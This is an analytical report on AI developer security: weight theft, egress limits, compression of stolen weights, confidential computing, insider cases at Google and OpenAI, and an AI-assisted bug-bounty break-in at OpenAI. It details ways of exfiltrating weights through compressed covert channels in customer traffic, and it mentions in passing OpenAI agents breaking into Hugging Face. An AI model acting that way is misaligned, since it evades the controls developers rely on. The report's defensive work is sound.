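Anthropic introduced an egress limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. RAND's experts had disagreed about this measure. The limit is one of more than 100 new security controls supporting the protections described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Many of the others are similar to those used at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic called the egress limit experimental and its first version preliminary.

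AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for models that could cause catastrophic harm. It is unrelated to RAND's SL3. The policy required ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the standard to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could do this, though it had not established that it could. Half of the standard covers filters that stop customers from getting such help, and the other half covers protection against model theft, which would let someone avoid the filters.

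### Who may reach the weights

An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who has taken over one employee's account must therefore still deceive or recruit someone else. The security team also has less legitimate access to monitor, so unusual access is easier to notice. All this works only if approvers read the reasons, which gets harder as the number of requests grows.

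Staff devices can run only programs on an approved list. The list blocks unfamiliar programs by default, including new malware that a virus scanner looking for known harmful programs might miss. Anthropic claims only that the list and its monitoring software together stop less sophisticated malware. An attacker can still misuse an approved program, such as a web browser.

Anthropic also tightened control over the repositories that hold weights and security code. Some changes need extra reviewers, engineers must sign every change cryptographically, and named teams own the critical parts. Claude helps to review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, which gives it a small role in protecting its own weights. Security and related jobs made up 5.2% of the company's staff, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the standard anticipated.

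The standard is meant to leave Anthropic "highly protected" against criminal gangs, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, corporate espionage teams, and state-sponsored groups that attack many targets with the same methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic in particular, along with roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that the model would not add much to the harm these attackers can already do, and it planned tests to confirm this. That is sensible for weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories needs little help from Opus 4. But the argument does not cover other reasons a state might want the model, such as catching up with American developers.

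The standard covers threats from "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not from "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. RAND's SL3 is stricter on this point because it requires protection against insiders who use their legitimate access.

### Why a large file is easier to guard

Model weights take much longer to copy than most other secrets, which are small. At one megabyte a second, a thief needs only ten seconds to copy a 10-megabyte document that describes a training method, and a company could hardly set a cap low enough to prevent that.

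As an example with invented figures, suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and data can leave the network at no more than one megabyte a second. A terabyte is a million megabytes, so copying the weights out would take a thief at least a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If the thief first compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, it would take at least 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

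Suppose also that the defender has a 10% chance each day of noticing the theft. The chance of noticing before the copy is complete is about 70% if the theft takes 11.6 days and about 11% if it takes 28 hours. A security team that reviewed its network records every Monday would certainly hold a review during the slower theft, but probably not during the faster one. To make the faster theft take 11.6 days again, the developer would have to lower the cap to 100 kilobytes a second.

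A cap that low interferes with legitimate work, because engineers need to move results and logs, and serving machines have to send answers to customers. Anthropic has not claimed that its own cap is low enough yet, but it expects to reach, "over time", a rate so low that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems. A more modest benefit came early, because setting any cap required the company to find out what data leaves its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic also sees the cap as preparation in case it one day has to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

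### How far a thief can shrink a model

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a stolen copy of a model could be. Companies already compress models by up to about fourfold to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed model to work well immediately. A thief can compress it further, because a copy that barely works can be repaired later with extra training.

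Each weight normally takes 16 bits. The researchers divided the weights into small groups and worked out a limited set of typical groups. They replaced each group with the number of the closest typical group, then did the same for the remaining errors, up to four times. To restore the model, they turned the numbers back into weights and trained the result on ordinary text and sample conversations.

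The full tests covered two open models from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The scores below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 56.5% |
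| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 70.5% |

The smaller model lost 1.6 percentage points at 14-fold compression, whereas AQLM, an established method, reduced its score to chance. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same repair, so the repair must have restored knowledge that survived in the compressed weights.

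Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression with minimal loss, which slightly overstates the result. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold, and the damage looks worse on their other measure, how well the model predicts ordinary web text. Before compression, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely next tokens, and afterwards among 40. A thief who wanted the model for demanding work might notice the difference.

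The 7-billion-weight model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, and a well-funded thief could afford far more, so the result does not prove that larger models are harder to compress. But the evidence for a small loss comes from only one small model. The evidence for 160-fold compression of Meta's Llama-3-70B is weaker still. The researchers measured how closely the restored weights matched the originals, but lacked the computing power to test what the restored model could do.

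They also worked out what compression would do for a thief who faces an egress limit. In their scenario, the attacker has already broken into a serving machine and can read the weights, but the developer inspects outgoing traffic and allows only normal-looking answers through. The attacker therefore opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. The time this takes, in days, is

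*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing each day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

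For a model of 1.8 trillion weights, a size chosen to roughly match GPT-4, they assumed up to 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of up to one tenth, 32-fold compression and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With the number of accounts and the hidden share at their maximums, the formulas give these results.

| What the service sends | Time, uncompressed | Time, compressed | Chance of finishing unnoticed, uncompressed | Chance of finishing unnoticed, compressed |
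|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 99% | over 99.9% |

Compression matters most for the text service, where it cuts the time a theft takes from sixteen years to about six months. A service that also sends voice has to let out so much data that compression barely changes the thief's chances. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the machines that run the language model from those that send finished images and speech to customers, so that the developer can tightly limit the data rate between them.

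The results depend heavily on rough inputs. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the compressed text theft would succeed about 15% of the time instead of 83%. Two hundred thousand accounts is also more than ten times the size of the cluster of users that OpenAI shut down in July 2026 for trying to extract its models' reasoning. The calculation treats detection as equally likely however busy the attacker is, and it ignores the computation needed to compress a huge model on a monitored machine. But it also leaves out anyone with physical access to the machine who could copy the weights onto a drive.

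### Three changes to the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights. First, they gave a 1.5-billion-weight model extra training that penalised similar patterns in different rows of its weights, because repeated patterns make a file easier to compress. This made the model only 3–10% harder to compress, which would add at most about three hours to the 28-hour theft in the invented example above.

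The second defence keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. Parts of a model multiply two tables of numbers, and only the product matters. If one table doubles and the other halves, the product stays the same. The researchers used a more complicated version of this trick, which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. The developer changes the tables at regular intervals, so pieces that a thief copies before a change do not fit with pieces copied after it.

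The unchanging product also helps the thief, because a standard calculation on it converts every version of the tables into a common form in which the pieces line up again. Brown and colleagues showed that a thief could get one layer of a model working again with little computation. Recovering all the layers at once proved much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down, but they concluded that it is not enough by itself.

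The third defence is a watermark, a hidden mark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read the whole mark after training the model further on 1.2 million tokens. They prefer this defence because it worked and takes little computation, but they did not test it against someone who deliberately tries to remove the mark. They also did not report whether it survives the heavy compression that, according to the rest of their study, would help a thief. A watermark cannot prevent theft, but it can help a developer find out which data centre leaked if the developer can examine the stolen copy. An intelligence service that kept the model to itself would not give the developer that chance.

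### Encrypted weights on rented machines

An egress limit takes effect only after a thief can read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to stop the thief earlier. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted thought that confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights were important, but neither is among the six projects they rated most cost-effective. This suggests that they expect hardware protection to be expensive. The rankings are the opinions of a little over 20 people and are not evidence that either technology will work.

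This protection is harder to provide on rented machines. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a model in training changes constantly and usually stays in a few closely managed clusters. A finished model, however, sits unchanged in the memory of many machines, often for long periods and in other companies' data centres. The developer controls the software on those machines but not the servers, the wiring or the other customers. Another customer's computer might reach a chip's memory over a shared network, or someone in the building might attach a device that records the data passing between the chip and its host.

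Confidential computing closes some of these routes. Current Nvidia hardware encrypts data on its way to the chip, but the weights are unencrypted in the chip's own memory, because the chip uses them constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it too much. Access rules protect that memory, but someone who can bypass them by probing the hardware may still read it. Every machine that works on the model must also support confidential computing, because a single machine without it breaks the protection for all of them. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of a 10–20% slowdown and say that most companies still serve their models without confidential computing.

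Their CloakLM software makes it harder to reconstruct a model from a copy of the memory. Serving programs normally store weights in long, orderly stretches, so a thief with a raw copy of the memory can work out where each part of the model begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters their contents around the memory and sends meaningless traffic over the connection to the chip when it would otherwise be idle. In a test, a published attack rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, the attack could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The researchers found no measurable effect on the speed of answers, although models took longer to load.

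The tests used models of 8 to 30 billion weights, far fewer than the 1.8 trillion in Brown and colleagues' scenario. The researchers could not build the hardware for a second attack, which records traffic on the wires, so they simulated the attack on a small image classifier. The dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, which still gives a security team little time to react. CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system and the software that manages its virtual machines are trustworthy. A cloud provider usually runs the virtual machine software, so CloakLM is more useful against the provider's other customers than against the provider.

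### The dispute over cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the machines that hold Claude's weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in a post there that Anthropic therefore breaches its own standard. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post.

Habryka noted that the attackers ASL-3 covers include corporate espionage teams. All three cloud companies offer Claude in many regions, so he inferred that copies of the weights are in many of their ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could alter the access records or send a new copy of the model to a machine of their choosing. Habryka thinks a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He pointed to a paper by Anthropic on the measures data centres would need to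 prevent this, and said that most of them were not yet standard practice.

He thought such a theft unlikely, putting the chance at about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He did not call Anthropic's use of their data centres especially reckless. He objected that Anthropic had made a specific promise it could not keep, which casts doubt on its other promises.

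Clinton replied that ASL-3 protections apply everywhere Anthropic runs its models, including at cloud providers, and that the company had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. According to the 2025 report, the protections include requiring partners to have access approvals, audit records, penetration tests and safeguards against their own insiders. These measures would make it hard for a technician to act alone, but they are less reassuring if the managers who run them give the order.

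According to Habryka, Clinton later told him that a policy change had already dealt with the concern. On 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders recruited or coerced by a foreign state, from the threats ASL-3 covers. This resolves the concern only if people at a cloud company count as insiders, but Habryka takes the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100.

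Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, first defended the wider meaning and said that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario. He then explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he did not believe partners had thousands of them. He was not sure why the policy refers to anyone with access to "systems that process model weights". He guessed that people who can reach the machines but have no authorised access would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he was not confident of this.

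Either reading causes problems for Anthropic. If everyone with access to the machines is an insider, Anthropic hasn't breached its standard, but the standard doesn't cover a large group of people who work close to the weights. Another commenter said that criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account, so a standard that excludes those insiders may not protect against criminals either. If only people with authorised access are insiders, the standard covers the rest of a cloud provider's staff, and Anthropic must be able to stop them on hardware it doesn't own.

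One commenter defended Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff, however senior, no means of reading a customer's data, and cited a review in which the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that protection. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such designs. Jain and colleagues describe chip memory that can be read, which partly supports him, but rebuilding 11 gigabytes of a model in a laboratory is much easier than stealing a full-sized one from a guarded data centre. An egress limit would help little against someone who can open the machine, because they would not need the network to take the model.

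Habryka makes a good case that the policy promised more than Anthropic intended. He is less convincing on how easily a theft would succeed, which outsiders cannot check because Anthropic is silent about its partners.

### What Anthropic promises now

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording, and that he now doubted whether such detailed commitments were a good idea. The next major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and was less detailed. It describes the argument that a developer should be able to make about the danger from its models. This replaces the previous approach of defining future safety levels by lists of required controls, which Anthropic now considers too rigid.

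The policy distinguishes between what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It may replace individual measures if the new ones are at least as robust. The matching recommendation for the industry includes precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is less specific than the old list of attackers.

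Anthropic's commitments fall further short of its recommendations as models become more dangerous. Once a model could help experts create weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, but itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It also recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and says developers should then also be protected against their own most privileged staff, including the chief executive. For that stage, Anthropic itself commits to researching much stronger security and keeping central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

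In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it had managed ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost but might find higher levels impossible without other developers and governments. It quoted RAND's statement that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND did not say this about SL4, so the quotation is weak support for declining to promise SL4. A better argument is that the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one stops. The policy makes an exception if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Anthropic would then delay development until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained, or until it lost the lead.

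Anthropic now sets out its more specific security goals in a separate roadmap. These goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic will report on its progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must describe its security measures and any important changes to them.

Anthropic's compliance framework of December 2025 may carry more legal weight. Anthropic says it covers the protection of weights and serves to meet California's SB 53, so breaking it could bring penalties. In July 2026 the company also said that its models still have two-party controls, and that vendors who host its infrastructure must undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. An audit can confirm that a cloud provider has proper controls, but is less likely to reveal whether a determined executive could get round them.

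Anthropic's August 2026 risk report named sophisticated insiders as a weakness. If Anthropic still uses the term as it did in May 2025, these are people who have access to the machines that process weights, or who can request it. Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for them to act alone. But once a colleague has approved a plausible request, Anthropic has to rely on its monitoring and its egress limit, and the limit covers only data that leaves over the network.

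## Insiders at Google and OpenAI

Egress limits slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Much of an AI company's other knowledge takes up far less space, and two recent criminal cases concern such knowledge. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied technical documents about the company's data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to a charge of secretly recording conversations at the company and is awaiting trial.

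### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among what he stole, but information about the machines that train models could be worth more to a new competitor than any one finished model.

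While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company in China. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China's computing infrastructure reach an international level. The application mattered in court because economic espionage, unlike ordinary theft of trade secrets, requires an intention to benefit a foreign government.

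Ding avoided notice by pasting material into Apple Notes, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those, according to the 2024 indictment described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. The indictment counted more than 500 files. Google confronted him only in December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads, when it learned that he was uploading files. Ding allegedly told an internal investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. In the same week, prosecutors said, he had a colleague scan his access badge three times to make it look as if he was in the building. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google soon learned that he had pitched his company at an investor conference, and the FBI obtained warrants to search his house and his cloud account.

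Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they raised the total to fourteen, seven for theft and seven for economic espionage. The jury convicted him on every count on 29 January 2026 after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15. An FBI official called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. The verdict establishes the theft and its purpose, and it did not depend on the story about the badge.

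Anthropic requires a second person's approval for access to its weights, but such a rule would have been hard to apply here. Few people need to open a weights file, but an engineer who works on data centre software has good reason to read documents about data centres, and no company could have a colleague approve each one. Google had a better chance of noticing that one employee was sending hundreds of files to a personal account.

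### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, and OpenAI estimates that someone put it there on or about 28 September. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which alleges that cameras filmed him near the room on several dates and that he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

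National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* gives more details from the complaint. On 5 October cameras allegedly filmed Alfozan looking behind the same television, and later that day security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Investigators also attribute to him a series of chatbot queries about building and hiding a recorder. The queries came from an account associated with his wife, but investigators say it shared several identifiers with his own.

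Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to research OpenAI's meeting rooms, its executives' whereabouts and their meetings with outside partners. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, drawing on the Financial Times, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. He allegedly asked it repeatedly about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, looked for information about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September, and later asked for any internal context, such as Slack messages.

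An AI agent can piece together an answer from many documents in a single request, while an employee using an ordinary search tool has to open them one by one. Accounts of the case describe what Alfozan asked Codex for, but they do not establish that it showed him anything he had no right to see. Prosecutors are now using the record of his requests against him.

Prosecutors have reported more evidence of recordings since the arrest. In a filing on 23 November, they said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, they also described AI-generated transcripts, signs that he had uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, and a photograph of a confidential document that appeared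 to set out terms for a partnership. Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings, with dozens of meetings in three weeks. If that is right, most of the recording happened before 28 September, so either the device was in the room earlier or there was another one, and nobody noticed for weeks.

Prosecutors have not established why he would have made the recordings. In October they suggested he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They pointed to his frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

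Some officials have made statements that go beyond the charge. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats". But in November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Having such material does not by itself prove theft, which also requires an intention to use it for the benefit of someone other than its owner.

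The 27 October indictment therefore accuses him only of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

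OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It also said AI had helped its security team identify him, but it did not answer requests for more information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

### Why research secrets are harder to guard than weights

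*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security scale to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. An algorithmic insight might be a new arrangement of a model's parts, a better way to clean training data, or a method for making a trained model answer faster. Much of what Ding took concerned hardware, which is a borderline case under this definition, but it was just as easy to copy.

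Insights are valuable because they reduce the computing a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date would need eight times as much computing to get the same result. A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, while a stolen method can improve every model later trained with it. To benefit from the method, the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them.

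Much of this value can fit in small files. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up about six megabytes. A transcript of 160 hours of nonstop talk at 150 words a minute would be about 1.4 million words, or under nine megabytes. Even under the one-megabyte-a-second cap in the earlier example, either file could leave the network in less than ten seconds. Someone using a recorder with its own memory card could carry the recordings out without using the network.

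The same insight also usually exists in several places. A training method may be in the code, a design document, a chat between two engineers and the memory of everyone who worked on it, so locking the code repository doesn't protect the other copies. The most valuable ideas aren't always the most complicated, either. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

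Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack. Most come from RAND's work on weights, but six are specific to insights, including surveillance inside a building, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and getting staff to reveal information in conversation. A hidden microphone may be enough to steal a research secret, while it is at most one step in a longer operation to steal weights. They also warn that an internal AI tool with broad access to code may show employees information from projects they aren't allowed to see. Security staff at leading AI companies had already called this a growing concern.

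The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information their work requires. RAND applies it more strictly from the second insight security level (ISL) upwards. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it and those of the corresponding security level for model weights.

| Level | Attackers | Main measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Amateurs and lone professionals | Good ordinary security, with some compartmentalisation from ISL2 | Small |
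| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Noticeable |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | State intelligence operations | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication, suppliers who see only part of the work | Likely to change how the whole organisation operates |

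A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. RAND does not tell developers which insights to keep secret, since some may do more good if others can use them. The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts and a review of earlier cases, so they are a reasonable guide to what a company should consider. However, nobody has tested how much leakage they prevent.

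An insider like Ding belongs at ISL3, as would Alfozan if the allegations are true. The use of Codex suggests a problem with compartments. An internal AI tool should open only the documents its user is allowed to open, but even that may not be enough. An executive's travel plans, a room booking and a message about catering may each be harmless, but an eavesdropper could combine them to work out which room to record and when. OpenAI could also have the tool flag employees who repeatedly ask about meetings unrelated to their jobs, though many of them will just be curious.

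### OpenAI's shared code repository

Reuters reported in November 2026, in an account carried by The Indian Express, that several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They took their complaints to senior leaders and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

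Their main example was OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that held most of the company's code. Any employee with access to code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but that protection is disappearing because an AI agent can search the code and explain the parts a thief wants. Outside researchers had also reached the repository in July 2026.

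OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor critical details of its models. This is a good answer to the fear that any engineer could steal a finished model. It is less complete on research secrets, because some of the most sensitive work may be kept outside those separate repositories, and a project can reveal a useful method without containing a critical detail of any model. The five people and OpenAI may also be describing different periods, since OpenAI and one of the five said that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work, some of which it used to document on GitHub and Slack.

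An earlier break-in supports the former employees' concern. In 2023 a hacker from outside OpenAI stole information about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to all staff, which means every employee could read details worth stealing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, wrote a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the hack.

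Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its test sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly, which does not contradict the complaint about its past practice. Outsiders have little means of checking either account.

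### What it costs to restrict staff

AI companies let staff see so much partly because the field grew out of universities, where researchers discuss unfinished work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture because it attracts good people and leads to new ideas. An engineer who can read another team's code may find a bug in it, reuse a solution or learn that an experiment has already failed. Under strict compartmentalisation, two teams could spend months on the same mistake.

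Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict to be more severe for insights than for weights. A developer can put weights behind an interface and let researchers continue most of their work, but protecting insights requires restricting conversations, documents and sometimes travel, which make up much of research.

Vetting also has drawbacks. US security clearances generally go only to citizens, while AI companies recruit worldwide. Alfozan was a permanent resident who had applied for citizenship. His lawyer, William Pernik, complained in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) that his client's place of birth had attracted the most attention. A company that treated foreign birth as a warning sign would lose capable researchers and still miss insiders born in the United States. Undisclosed outside employment, as in Ding's case, is a much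 better sign of a conflict of interest.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. This describes the incentive well and fits what the five people told Reuters, but it does not show that trading security for speed is good even for the company. If a rival obtains a method that took a year to develop, the developer loses some of the lead that speed was supposed to give it. Managers are likely to give too much weight to delays, because they see a slow project every week but may never learn of a theft.

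OpenAI also appears to have become more willing to accept delay. One person told Reuters that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. He did this after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face but before anyone found the recorder, so worry about insiders may not have been the main reason.

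Checking meeting rooms for hidden devices, disabling unused USB ports and investigating large uploads to personal accounts would burden researchers very little and would not restrict the exchange of ideas. Each measure addresses something that happened at Google or allegedly happened at OpenAI. Restricting access to code would hinder research more, but a company can start with finished training methods and leave early ideas open, since those gain most from discussion and are often wrong anyway. The case for going on to ISL4 is weaker while no one has measured how much research would be lost.

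## Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic by outside researchers

In 2026 two small security companies, starting with no inside access, reached OpenAI's code repository and Anthropic's Slack messages. Both worked under bug bounty programmes, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays them for what they report. Both used AI models for part of the work.

### Hacktron's route into OpenAI's code

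On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts by combining two serious flaws. They describe the break-in under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

The first flaw was on OpenAI's public forum for software developers. The forum runs on Discourse, another company's program, which uses an open-source program to decode some uploaded pictures. The forum's copy of that decoder had a memory error, and an attacker could exploit it with a specially made picture to run commands on the server. A corrected version of the decoder already existed, but according to *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026), nobody had treated the correction as a security fix, so it never reached the edition the forum used.

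The second flaw, in OpenAI's shared sign-in system, let the researchers go beyond the discussion forum and into employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex was connected to the company's private code. To prove what they could reach, the researchers used an employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the monorepo, the shared repository that former employees had worried about.

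Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the code that exploited the decoder after the older Opus 4.8 failed. The researchers did the rest by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They had a version of Claude with looser restrictions, which Anthropic gives to approved security researchers, so Claude might have refused an ordinary customer. The operation took less than three days and cost under $3,000 in model use, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). The dollar figure excludes the researchers' time and skill.

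Trent thinks the headlines gave Claude too much credit. People chose the target and found the outdated decoder, and a flaw in OpenAI's sign-in let them into the repository. He is right that better maintenance would have stopped them. But the older model's failure suggests that AI also helped, at least by speeding up the attack. Hacktron argues that the complexity of code once protected ordinary companies, because turning a bug into a reliable attack took rare expertise, and that a model can now do this work.

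OpenAI thanked the researchers and did not dispute that they got in. It fixed the flaws within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. The payment covered only the sign-in flaw because the forum software was outside the bounty programme.

Hacktron says it reached the monorepo, which is compatible with OpenAI's statement that the monorepo holds no model weights. The researchers say they stopped once they had their proof and did not study or download any code. Rootxharsh and colleagues write that the accounts involved could "potentially" have opened many other connected services, but they did not explore how far an intruder could have gone. Submitting a change is also less serious than making one, because a proposed change normally needs approval before it takes effect.

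Three people working for three days have roughly the resources of the attackers that RAND's SL2 is meant to stop. This reflects poorly on OpenAI, but it is not enough to rate the company on RAND's scale, which covers only the security of model weights, because Hacktron did not reach any.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

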